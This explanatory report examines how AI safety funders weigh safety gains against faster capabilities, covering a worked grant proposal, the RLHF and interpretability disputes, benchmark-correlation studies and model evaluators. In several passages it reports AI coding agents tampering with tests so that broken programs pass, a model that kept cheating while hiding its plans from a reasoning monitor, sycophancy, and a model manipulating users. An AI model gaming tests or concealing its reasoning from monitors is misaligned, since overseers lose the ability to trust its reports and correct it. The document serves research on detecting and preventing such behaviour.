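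In other parts of the guide, Open Philanthropy welcomed gains in capability. It invited applicants to use interpretability to get the best possible performance out of a model during testing, and noted that strong versions of this work could serve as "post-training capability augmentation". It also preferred new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI that had some chance of matching current models in computing efficiency. This preference makes sense because companies are unlikely to adopt a safe design that costs ten times as much to run. But the closer a new design is to being competitive, the more it will interest people who care only about performance.

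The chance of harm was not a first-stage criterion for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists "consideration of potential risks and mitigation strategies" under feasibility, so it seems to mean risks to the project. The institute also asks how the research fits the needs of industry or regulators. This could help a proposal that companies are eager to use, whereas the Cooperative AI Foundation might mark it down. At the second stage, a panel applied further criteria that the guidance doesn't list, and each funder could use its own. UK AISI names OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic among the project's backers, so some of those funders also sell AI. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

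A funder with no written criterion may still discuss privately whether a project would speed up capabilities, as a Coefficient officer would have to if a senior colleague raised it. But applicants know their own methods best, and they have little reason to mention the risk unless asked.

### The X-risk analysis questions

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by machine learning researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, proposes a way to assess whether research will speed up AI capabilities. It includes a sheet of 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own work. A grant reviewer could have applicants fill in the sheet, and the reviewer could then check the answers.

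The first eight questions are about whether the work would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Applicants explain which dangers the work addresses, directly or indirectly, and describe a future situation in which it would help. They also say whether their results depend on strong assumptions, whether any practical system could ever do the task much better than people, and whether the approach needs people to be reliable. Another question is whether the method comes at the expense of general capabilities or economic usefulness, because companies under competitive pressure may drop a method that does.

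The next six questions cover the balance between safety and capabilities:

- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- How might it hasten general capabilities, or bring forward the danger?
- Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already work on?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or carrying out clear instructions?
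- Among people, does the ability in question go along with general cognitive ability or education?
- Does the work make AI safer along with, or as a result of, making it more capable?

The last question covers anything else. Hendrycks and Mazeika cautioned that no single answer is decisive, and a reviewer who rejected work over a single "yes" would reject almost everything. For example, their list of general goals includes carrying out clear instructions, so most work that makes models behave as intended gets at least one "yes".

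The question about how the work might speed up capabilities is probably the most useful to a reviewer, because applicants have to argue against their own project. The reviewer can compare the answer with the four routes described above. An applicant who cannot think of any way the work could help capabilities has probably not considered the question carefully.

To illustrate the question about human ability, suppose a team trains a model to score better on a medical ethics exam. People with more education tend to do better on such exams, and a more capable model probably would too. The higher score may therefore reflect only greater knowledge, and the next model might reach it without any safety research.

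The sheet leaves out some things a funder needs to know: what would happen without the project, who would use the results, and whether the researchers have to publish all of them.

### Four tests for a reviewer

Together, the sheet and the funders' criteria suggest four tests.

**Would AI companies do this anyway, and how soon?** The reviewer should ask this separately about the part of a project that helps capabilities and the part that helps safety. Suppose that for each month the grant brings them forward, the capabilities part does 2 units of harm and the safety part does 1 unit of good. If companies would have produced both a year later, the grant is worth 12 − 24 = −12. But if they would have produced the capabilities part after two months and the safety part after a year, the grant is worth 12 − 4 = +8. Commercial value is a clue to how soon companies would do the work, which is one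 reason to ask about it.

One way to judge whether a project helps safety more than capabilities is to imagine that the next generation of models differs only in being more capable. If the problem it addresses would then disappear, the project is probably capabilities research, even if it is called safety research. If the problem would stay the same or get worse, as with a model that deceives its supervisors, the project is more likely to help safety. Researchers have also tried to measure statistically how much safety and capabilities overlap.

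**Who will use it first?** A technique that needs access to a model's internal workings is most useful to the company that owns the model and to people who work with openly released models. A reviewer can ask the applicant to name the first likely user, then ask that user how they would use the result. Within a company, the team that guards against misbehaviour might use the same tool very differently from the team that sells its products.

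**Can the research be published in part?** A paper can report that a method works without including the training data or polished software. Withholding results can slow down other safety researchers, so the reviewer should look for the component whose release would advance capabilities most.

### A worked proposal

Suppose three university researchers ask for $405,000 over 18 months to study cheating by AI coding agents, which sometimes tamper with the tests that check their work so that a broken program appears to pass. The team wants to build a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect this cheating as it happens. They will write 5,000 automatically scored programming tasks, and in the last six months they will train a model, penalizing it whenever the probe detects cheating. They intend to publish everything.

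The reviewer first considers whether the project would help safety. Open Philanthropy said that earlier researchers had used probes to detect this kind of tampering, but it knew of no such methods that had yet proved useful for realistic oversight. The reviewer therefore asks the team to compare the probe with a simpler alternative, such as a second model that reads the agent's code. If the alternative works just as well, there's little reason to fund the probe.

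The applicants acknowledge that better monitoring could speed up capabilities by making coding agents more popular. The reviewer finds two other ways the project might do so. A company could train its agents on the 5,000 tasks, because they come with automatic scoring. The penalty might also produce an agent that fixes the program instead of cheating, which is what customers want.

Customers complain when an agent gives them broken code, so companies will penalize obvious cheating with or without the grant. The reviewer guesses that the training phase would put them four months ahead of where they would otherwise be. Companies lose much less from cheating that customers never notice, so the reviewer guesses that the probe would arrive 18 months earlier with the grant. The other estimates are also guesses.

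| Part of the project | Months brought forward | Safety benefit per month | Harm from capabilities per month | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for hidden cheating | 18 | 2 | 0.5 | +27 |
| Tasks, published in full | 6 | 1 | 2 | −6 |
| Training with the penalty | 4 | 1 | 3 | −8 |

The total is +13, so a reviewer who could only accept or reject the proposal should accept it. But removing the training phase raises the total to +21. If the team also shares the tasks only with organizations that test AI models, the reviewer estimates that the tasks' monthly benefit falls to 0.8 and their monthly harm to 0.2, making them worth 6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3.6. Both changes together raise the total to +30.6.

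The reviewer then calls two companies that might be the first to use the probe. A safety team at one would use it to monitor agents that work on the company's own software. A manager at the other says a good probe would let the company sell agents to customers who now insist on human supervision. If many companies used the probe to sell agents this way, its harm might be 2.5 a month instead of 0.5. The probe would then be worth 18 × (2 − 2.5) = −9, and the whole revised project would be worth −5.4.

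The reviewer puts the chance of this at 25%. The expected value of the probe is 0.75 × 27 − 0.25 × 9 = 18, and including the tasks brings the project's expected value to 21.6. The reviewer recommends $270,000 for the first 12 months, to be paid only after the team agrees in writing to restrict the tasks. The team could still carry out the training phase with money from another funder.

The recommendation depends heavily on the reviewer's 25% estimate. If the reviewer had put the chance at 90%, the project would have come out at −1.8. The reviewer could not have settled the figure by reading the proposal, because the figure depends on how companies would respond if the research succeeded.

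### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has been in use for years, but people still disagree about whether research on it did more good than harm. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique and worked on it at OpenAI, defended his work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023).

He argued that people who want to supervise AI on tasks too difficult for humans to judge must first learn to train it on tasks that humans can judge. Human feedback was the simplest way to do this, and researchers needed it working before they could study its failures or build anything more advanced. He thought it had a fairly small effect on the pace of AI progress, because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful, such as training them to imitate good conversations.

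Christiano also argued that holding back the technique would have had a downside later. The underlying models were already capable but awkward to use. If they had stayed that way for longer, people would have underestimated AI, and progress would have been more sudden once someone made the models easier to use. He did not defend all later work on human feedback. He wanted alignment researchers to work on real alignment problems and not to assume that any improvement in the technique was progress on safety.

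Critics, including Oliver Habryka, replied that the technique was important to ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT set off a rush of investment and competition. On this view, a few months' delay in 2022 would have been valuable even if someone else had eventually built a similar product. A second criticism was that human feedback makes a model look well behaved without making it trustworthy, so people might give it more responsibility than they should.

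Training language models with human feedback had a large commercial effect. OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained by a similar method. Within two months, Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in the company.

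Later research gives some support to Christiano's claim that imitation could have achieved much of what reinforcement learning did. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) trained a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. People judged its answers to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. But by 2023 developers knew what a good AI assistant looked like, which a company in 2021 would have had to work out for itself. The experiment makes a delay of several years look unlikely, but it is compatible with a delay of many months.

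The worry about appearances has also proved partly right. Open Philanthropy cites research in which human raters missed many errors in model-written text, along with early evidence that training can teach models to exploit such blind spots. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, and attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These failures also support Christiano's argument, since he had wanted a working technique partly so that researchers could study how it fails.

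Human-feedback research probably brought the commercial AI boom forward by months rather than years. Whether that did more harm than good depends on what people would have done with the extra time. In 2022, few governments were working on advanced AI, and there were far fewer safety researchers than now. If the boom itself persuaded many governments and researchers to start, a delay would have helped much less than its length suggests.

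### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability could help people build stronger models, just as understanding why an engine wastes fuel can help an engineer build a better one. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* is one example of this in AI. Open Philanthropy also mentions that interpretability may identify parts of a model that amount to "noise", and some researchers have found that removing them can improve performance.

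The usual reply is that interpretability research has rarely sped up AI capabilities. AI companies have made most of their progress through more computing power, more data and better training, without needing to understand what goes on inside their models. Open Philanthropy noted in 2025 that there were few cases in which interpretability did better than methods that don't look inside the model. In one study that its guide cites, adjusting a model's internal features to reduce bias worked no better than careful prompting.

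This reply is a weaker defence of grants than it first appears. Interpretability that is too weak to improve models may also be too weak to make them safe. Funders hope the research will make interpretability much more powerful, which may also make it more useful for capabilities. The safety case is strongest for uses such as detecting deception, where a company gains little commercially and has few other ways to get the information.

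Since 2025 the argument has concentrated on whether developers should use interpretability during training, as in the last phase of the worked proposal. In a related experiment, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model whenever a monitor detected plans to cheat on coding tasks in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its plans. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from this in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should never train a model against the tools they use to check its thinking. A model trained against a probe might likewise learn to cheat in a way that the probe doesn't detect.

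Not every technique carries this risk to the same extent. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery. When the researchers added such a pattern during training, the model itself picked up less of the trait, with little loss of general ability. The training did not reward the model for hiding anything from a monitor. Open Philanthropy also listed latent adversarial training among its favourite topics in 2025. Researchers using this technique search for internal states that make a model misbehave, then train it to behave well even in those states.

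The dispute grew in early 2026, when Goodfire, an interpretability company, promoted using a model's internals to control what it learns. Critics worried that developers would lose their best means of checking models. Another objection is that the methods could speed up capabilities, because a company could use control over what a model learns to build a better product. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He pointed out that safety researchers had been doing such work for some time. He didn't know whether it would be good to use these methods on the most advanced models, but thought it would be a mistake not to do the research needed to find out. He also expected the methods to be hard to fit into companies' current training systems, so he didn't think companies would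 adopt them soon.

Nanda's reply is more convincing about small experiments than about finished tools. If a study shows that models learn to evade probes, companies have a reason for caution. But companies can use a fast, reliable system for training large models with probes even if no one has established whether models learn to evade them. A funder could therefore pay for the study but not the system, or ask the team to keep some probes out of training and use them to check the model.

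### Whether safety and capabilities can be separated

All these tests assume that a reviewer can distinguish safety from capabilities, and some researchers doubt that anyone can. A model that misunderstands its instructions is both less safe and less capable. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) found that human feedback made small models worse at standard language tasks but large models better at most of them. In the large models, that method could not produce the safer behaviour without the gain in performance. If most safety work is like this, a funder that avoids work that improves capabilities will also avoid important safety work.

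A funder only has to judge which of two projects has the better balance of safety and capabilities progress, even if it can't cleanly separate the two. A probe that monitors an agent and a penalty used to train it both involve some capabilities research, but the penalty involves more. The NSF's clause relies on this kind of judgment, since it excludes only projects that improve safety "primarily" by improving standard performance. The Long-Term Future Fund manager also weighs the balance, guessing that research makes about ten times as much progress on its intended goal as it does incidentally on the other. If he is right, a typical safety project is worth funding unless one unit of capabilities progress does more harm than ten units of safety progress do good.

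A project's safety benefits are a weaker argument for funding it when its side effects spread much further. A project might make ten times as much progress on safety as on capabilities in the laboratory, but companies may then use the capabilities work in every product and ignore the safety work. So the reviewer also has to ask who will use the results.

The Cooperative AI Foundation considers it unsettled how far researchers can develop the beneficial abilities involved in cooperation between AI systems ahead of the harmful ones. It has invited research on this question, including on whether particular abilities are likely to help or hinder cooperation overall. In the meantime, its reviewers have to judge proposals using distinctions that the foundation is still paying researchers to test.

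## Putting numbers on the trade-off between safety and speed

A reviewer who can't cleanly separate safety from capabilities can still try to measure how far they overlap. The main attempt so far is *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and several universities. They compared dozens of AI models on safety and capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress, which they suspected some researchers do to appeal to grantmakers.

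### From benchmark scores to a correlation

The method has four steps.

1. Ren and colleagues collected each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medical questions, common-sense reasoning and similar skills. Their main analysis used 26 chat models.
2. They rescaled every benchmark to the same average and spread, so that none counted for more because of its units.
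3. They combined the 12 results into one capability score per model. This was a weighted sum, with the weights chosen to spread the models as far apart as possible (statisticians call it the first principal component). It captured about 71% of the variation in the results. A very small Qwen model scored −7.56, for example, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.
4. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, always counting a higher score as safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

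The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If *g* is the gap between a model's capability rank and its safety rank, and there are *n* models without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of *g*²) / (*n*³ − *n*). Suppose five models, listed from most to least capable, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth for safety. The gaps are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give something near 0.

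| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers very hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
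| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

GPQA is in the table because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance tests, the SAT and ACT, correlate at about 0.82, and that pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 0.68 on average. By that standard, the first four rows of the table are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capabilities. Correlations with the amount of computing power used in training were similar.

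### What a funder can learn from the figure

A high correlation mainly helps funders judge what would happen without the grant. If an applicant promises to raise scores on TruthfulQA, the next generation of models will probably score higher anyway. The result for ETHICS supports the previous section's concern that a better score on the medical ethics exam might reflect only greater knowledge.

A correlation between safety and capability scores across different models doesn't show that an applicant's project would speed up capabilities, because a grant usually pays for a technique that someone applies to a given model. For example, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its results, correlates at 0.96 with accuracy across language models, yet researchers can properly use it to compare two techniques on the same model. A funder should therefore ask applicants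 to test their technique on one model and report the model's safety and capability scores before and after.

Ren and colleagues doubt that such a norm would last, because developers face pressure to raise their scores on popular benchmarks by any means, including a bigger model. They prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built one for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. They pressure a model to state something false, ask it about the same fact neutrally, and count a lie only when the two answers contradict each other. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more factually accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

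A low correlation is harder to interpret. It may mean that a benchmark measures something other than capability, but random scores would also produce a correlation near zero. With 26 models and no real relationship, chance would produce a correlation above 0.39 or below -0.39 about one time in twenty. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the study's data for nine benchmarks, and many of them barely correlate with one another, apart from three that all test jailbreaks. So even if none of these benchmarks is really measuring capability, together they do not provide a measure of safety.

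A strongly negative figure means that a problem gets worse as models improve. WMDP is almost certain to have a negative figure, because a model loses points for knowing more biology. A funder can learn from the figure that the danger is growing, but not whether a particular project would reduce it.

### Whether the results hold up

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* presented the study to AI safety researchers. A commenter objected that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so the correlations may reflect the history of AI development rather than the benchmarks themselves. The commenter added that choosing models with extra safety training could lower a correlation. A co-author agreed that the figures depend on the choice of models, but defended them as "a practical starting point" for working out which safety problems will persist.

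The figures also change over time. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more misconceptions, but even larger ones later did better. A funder who relied on the early correlation would have expected the problem to grow. According to the study, sycophancy might follow the same course.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report a test whose correlation with general knowledge depended heavily on the choice of models and scoring method, so an applicant could truthfully report any of three different correlations. In the test, models read records of what AI agents did and judged which were unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at 0.85 with general knowledge in the first nine models they tried, but at only 0.16 in 20 models. When they also gave credit for spotting unsafe records, the correlation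 in the same 20 models was 0.71.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to an independent replication, supports the broad finding. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

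The two studies differ somewhat on bias. The 2024 study found mostly low correlations, while Desai and colleagues found that the usual accuracy score on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, correlates more with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias. This may be partly because the 2024 study split BBQ in two. The correlation was −0.37 for questions the accompanying text doesn't answer and 0.77 for questions it does.

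Results for AI agents are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety, while *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that stronger models are generally safer when they operate a computer. An agent too weak to do anything also does no harm, so *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates inability to act from safe choices in eight agents that operate phones. General performance correlated at 0.91 with taking a relevant action at all, but only at 0.24 with choosing a safe action once the agent took one. Eight agents are too few for either figure to be precise.

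*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, gives little reason to expect safety to improve by itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and slightly lower on avoiding harm.

A project can also improve one safety score while worsening another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three factors explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, with correlations of around −0.7 between the two kinds of score. A funder who pays for work to increase refusals should ask for both scores.

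The general claim that many safety benchmarks partly measure capability has held up in these tests. But the individual correlations are too unstable for ranking proposals, and a funder can learn more from the applicant's own before-and-after results.

A benchmark score doesn't measure how much a project would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how serious each failure is. They point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the actual harm.

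### A break-even sum

To weigh safety against speed, a funder can express both in the same unit, the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Suppose a grant lowers that probability by *b* through its safety benefits. It also brings dangerous AI forward by *d* days, and each of those days adds *h* to the probability because people have less time to prepare. Then:

**Net benefit = *b* − *d* × *h***

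The worked proposal in the previous section had the same structure, but it used arbitrary units of harm and months instead of days. The numbers below are also invented.

A reviewer might estimate *b* by multiplying smaller guesses. If a project has a 2% chance of success, a successful result has a 5% chance of changing what the leading company does, and that change would lower the risk by one percentage point, then *b* is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 10 in a million.

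Suppose that a year's delay would also lower the risk by one percentage point. Then *h* is 0.01 divided by 365, or about 27 in a million per day. The grant breaks even when *d* equals *b* divided by *h*, which is 0.365 days, or about nine hours. If it brings dangerous AI forward by two hours, it does more good than harm in expectation, but a full day would raise the expected risk by a net 27 − 10 = 17 in a million.

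The answer depends heavily on the value of a delay.

| Reduction in risk from a year's delay | Added risk per day of acceleration | Break-even acceleration for this grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 27 in a million | about 9 hours |
| 0.1 percentage points | 2.7 in a million | about 3.7 days |
| None | 0 | no limit |

Someone might choose a low figure because they expect people to waste the extra time, for instance because governments will act only once AI looks dangerous. The figure could even be negative. Paul Christiano argued, in defence of human feedback, that holding a technique back makes later progress more sudden. If that effect were large enough, speeding up AI would count in a grant's favour. A day gained when researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study could also be worth more than a day gained now.

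### When someone else would have done the work

The value of *d* also depends on how soon companies would have done the work anyway. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and the project produces a method that makes capabilities research 0.1% faster. If nobody else would have found the method, the grant brings dangerous AI forward by 0.1% of 1,825 days, or 1.8 days. If a company would have found it three months later, the grant speeds up only three months of research and brings dangerous AI forward by about two hours.

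The same reasoning applies to the safety benefit. If another group would have produced the safety result three months later, the grant only makes it available three months sooner. Assuming the benefit builds up evenly over five years, *b* falls to 5% of its original value.

| What happens without the grant | Safety benefit, in millionths | Harm from acceleration, in millionths | Net benefit, in millionths |
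|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does either part | 10 | 50 | −40 |
| Others do the capabilities part three months later | 10 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
| Others do both parts three months later | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |

When others would soon have done both parts, the grant matters less, but a bad grant stays bad.

### A small field beside a large industry

A funder can also estimate *d* by comparing its grant with the AI industry's own research. Suppose AI companies spend $50 billion a year on capabilities research, and the funder gives $500,000 to a safety project. The Long-Term Future Fund manager quoted at the start guessed that research advances its intended goal about ten times as much as it incidentally advances other goals. If so, the grant advances capabilities as much as $50,000 of capabilities research would. That is a millionth of what the industry spends in a year, so the grant brings dangerous AI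 forward by a millionth of a year, or about 32 seconds.

If each year of delay lowers the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point, a grant that brings dangerous AI forward by 32 seconds raises the risk by 0.01 in a million. The grant's benefit, a risk reduction of 10 in a million, is a thousand times larger. Making $1 billion of such grants, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026, would bring dangerous AI forward by about 18 hours. The grants would be worth making if together they lowered the risk by more than 0.002 percentage points.

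This estimate assumes that a dollar of spillover from safety research is worth about as much to companies as a dollar they spend themselves. That is reasonable for most projects but badly wrong for a few. The researchers who developed training with human feedback were a tiny part of the industry, and their work probably brought the commercial boom forward by months. If one safety grant in 10,000 brought dangerous AI forward by three months, the average grant would bring it forward by 13 minutes, about 25 times the estimate from spending. If one in 250 did, the average would be about nine hours, and the example grant would only break even.

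The typical side effect of a safety project hardly matters compared with the chance of a rare breakthrough. Reviewers should therefore spend less time estimating each proposal's ordinary spillover and more time looking for a breakthrough that could change how every company trains its models.

### Whether such sums are worth doing

AI safety grantmakers seldom use numbers to weigh safety against speed. According to 80,000 Hours, they mostly rely on personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. Quick calculations help them with narrower questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or how likely a bill is to pass Congress. Coefficient Giving wants each dollar of its global health and wellbeing grants to do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, but it does not apply that bar to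 AI safety.

The reluctance is reasonable. The example's *b* is the product of three guesses, and if all three are too low or all three are too high by a factor of three, *b* is wrong by a factor of 27. The break-even point could then lie anywhere between about 20 minutes and ten days. The value of a delay is even less certain, and a funder who gets it wrong will repeat the mistake in every grant.

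The formula may also leave out the most important harm. A grant could help a careless company overtake a careful one without changing the date at which anyone builds dangerous AI, so *d* would be zero and the formula would include no harm. Suppose a catastrophe is 10 percentage points more likely if the careless company leads, and the grant raises the chance that it leads by one in 10,000. The added risk is 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001, which cancels the whole safety benefit. A funder can add this risk as a third term, but the reviewer would have to make two more guesses and may not know which company would gain.

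The usual reply is that a funder who refuses to calculate still relies on the same guesses. Suppose a grantmaker believes that a year's delay is worth a one-percentage-point reduction in risk, and approves a project that would probably bring dangerous AI forward by two days. For the approval to make sense, the grantmaker must believe that the project lowers the risk by at least 55 in a million, more than five times the benefit in the example. If the grantmaker writes that belief down, a colleague can challenge it. Two reviewers who disagree about a grant can also compare their numbers to see whether they differ over the research or over the value of a delay. Investigating the applicant further would not settle the second question.

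The reply is a persuasive argument for writing the guesses down, but not for trusting the total. For an ordinary $500,000 project with no realistic chance of a breakthrough, the benefit in the example was a thousand times the harm. The benefit would still exceed the harm if *b* were 27 times too high and *h* ten times too low. For a project with a one-in-250 chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by three months, a small change in any input reverses the answer. In that case, the reviewer would do better to change the grant, for instance by funding only the part least likely to produce the breakthrough.

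## Organizations that test and benchmark AI models

Some of the groups that AI safety donors support test AI models rather than making them safer themselves. They write the tests, run them, and publish some of what they find. The results can help governments decide when to intervene, but they can also help companies build better products.

### Why funders pay for testing

A company can't guard against an ability it doesn't know its model has. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, several universities and other organizations argued that developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or strong manipulation. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Beth Barnes, who led the testing team that is now the nonprofit METR, wanted someone to check whether potentially dangerous systems are safe before anyone builds them, and certainly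 before they get access to the internet.

Many companies have promised to add safeguards once their models reach certain abilities. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a virus, it will not release the model without working safeguards. This "if-then commitment" fails if testing misses the ability. Open Philanthropy warned in a request for proposals on testing that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected of them.

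In August 2026, the European Union's AI Office gained the power to enforce rules on the most advanced models, but Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes it and its British and American counterparts as small teams that need outside expertise. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, made three grants for testing, totaling $763,000.

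The largest of the three, $500,000, went to a team at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. The team had found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when made directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from the funder's explanation of its own grant, but it describes a specific change to a product, and few safety grants can be linked to one.

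### Four charges against evaluators

One objection to benchmarks is that companies can train models on them, as they could on the automatically scored tasks in the worked proposal. Training on the tasks may give a model a general ability, which the benchmark has then helped to build. If the model learns only those particular tasks, its score misleads anyone who relies on it.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some or all of their tasks private. They can also point out that rich companies write or buy their own training tasks. This defence is stronger for another set of coding problems than for the first good test of an ability nobody knew how to measure.

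A second source of harm is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through prompting, tools or further training. Evaluators need to do this well to avoid reporting that a dangerous model is harmless, but in doing so they may discover better ways to use the model. In 2023 ARC Evals, now called METR, acknowledged in *Managing risks of our own work* that it had influenced Auto-GPT, a popular program that let a language model pursue a goal through many steps. It reported that the program's developer said a description of its tests had inspired him.

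ARC Evals thought someone would soon have built a similar program anyway, since developers had already independently created LangChain, a related tool. An evaluator can also publish a model's score without the prompts and tools that produced it, but this makes the result harder for other researchers to check.

Critics also worry that if an evaluator publishes a striking result, such as a model doing work that takes a programmer a day, investors may put more money into AI. Defenders answer that investors can already watch demonstrations and read sales figures, while officials have fewer sources of information. Both sides are guessing how much an evaluator's results add to what investors already know.

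The last criticism is that passing a test gives false assurance. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a company releases all 100 with safeguards that prevent three quarters of the harm. The remaining harm equals that of 2.5 dangerous models without safeguards. If an evaluator catches six of the 10 and the company holds those back, keeping the safeguards on the rest reduces the harm to that of one dangerous model without safeguards. But if the company removes the safeguards from every model that passes, it releases four dangerous models without safeguards, which causes more harm than if it had done no testing and kept the safeguards on all 100.

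An evaluator can answer this charge by stating clearly what its test did not cover, though this only helps if the people who decide on safeguards read the statement. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* corrected the impression that METR had formally audited leading models. It also quoted METR's earlier warning that judging GPT-4 reliably would require testing the final version and letting the evaluators train it further themselves.

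### Christiano's defence and his best critic

Paul Christiano made the fullest case for publishing this kind of information in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He ran the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that housed ARC Evals, so he was defending a project he had helped start. He wanted evaluators to share their tasks, results and observations about what AI agents do well and badly. He even favored sharing small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results.

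An agent here is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. Christiano considered agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI because they divide a task into steps that people can read. Companies also have less need to build a stronger, less understandable model if a well-designed agent can do the job with a weaker one.

As in his defence of human feedback, he worried that leaving easy improvements undiscovered would make later progress more sudden, especially if people spent billions on larger models and little on agents. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day, half a day would be regained later, because companies would already have made the easy improvements. A later day, when more people are working on visible dangers, might be worth about twice as much as a day now. On these figures, the loss and the gain cancel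 out (−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0). He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days for the time regained, which would put the total between −1 and +0.8.

The rest of Christiano's argument does not depend on agents. Companies that underestimate a model will spend too little on security, and may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond to what AI can visibly do. The people pushing AI forward fastest already know the models well, so published results are mostly news to everyone else. Christiano thought that realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

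Oliver Habryka made the best criticism in a reply to Christiano's post. He thought sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall, but he rejected the claim that better agents would be safer. He expected companies to train agents end to end on complicated simulated tasks, rewarding them for the result. The agents would then do more of their planning internally, where people can't read it. Christiano replied that this kind of training would make at most a marginal difference to performance.

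Habryka's prediction has held up better. Companies now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, heavily to train models for long tasks. Christiano was right that models would gain a lot from reasoning in text before answering, but the OpenAI experiment described earlier showed that a model can learn to hide its plans when writing that text. His argument about easy improvements is also weaker now because, by his own account, an area gives back more time when few people are investing in it, and agents have since attracted a lot of money.

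Christiano later said that the sections on understanding were probably more important, and another commenter agreed that those sections could justify sharing results even without the claims about agents. But the sections rest on Christiano's wild guess about the ratio of benefits to harms. If he overestimated that ratio tenfold, the harms would equal or exceed the benefits.

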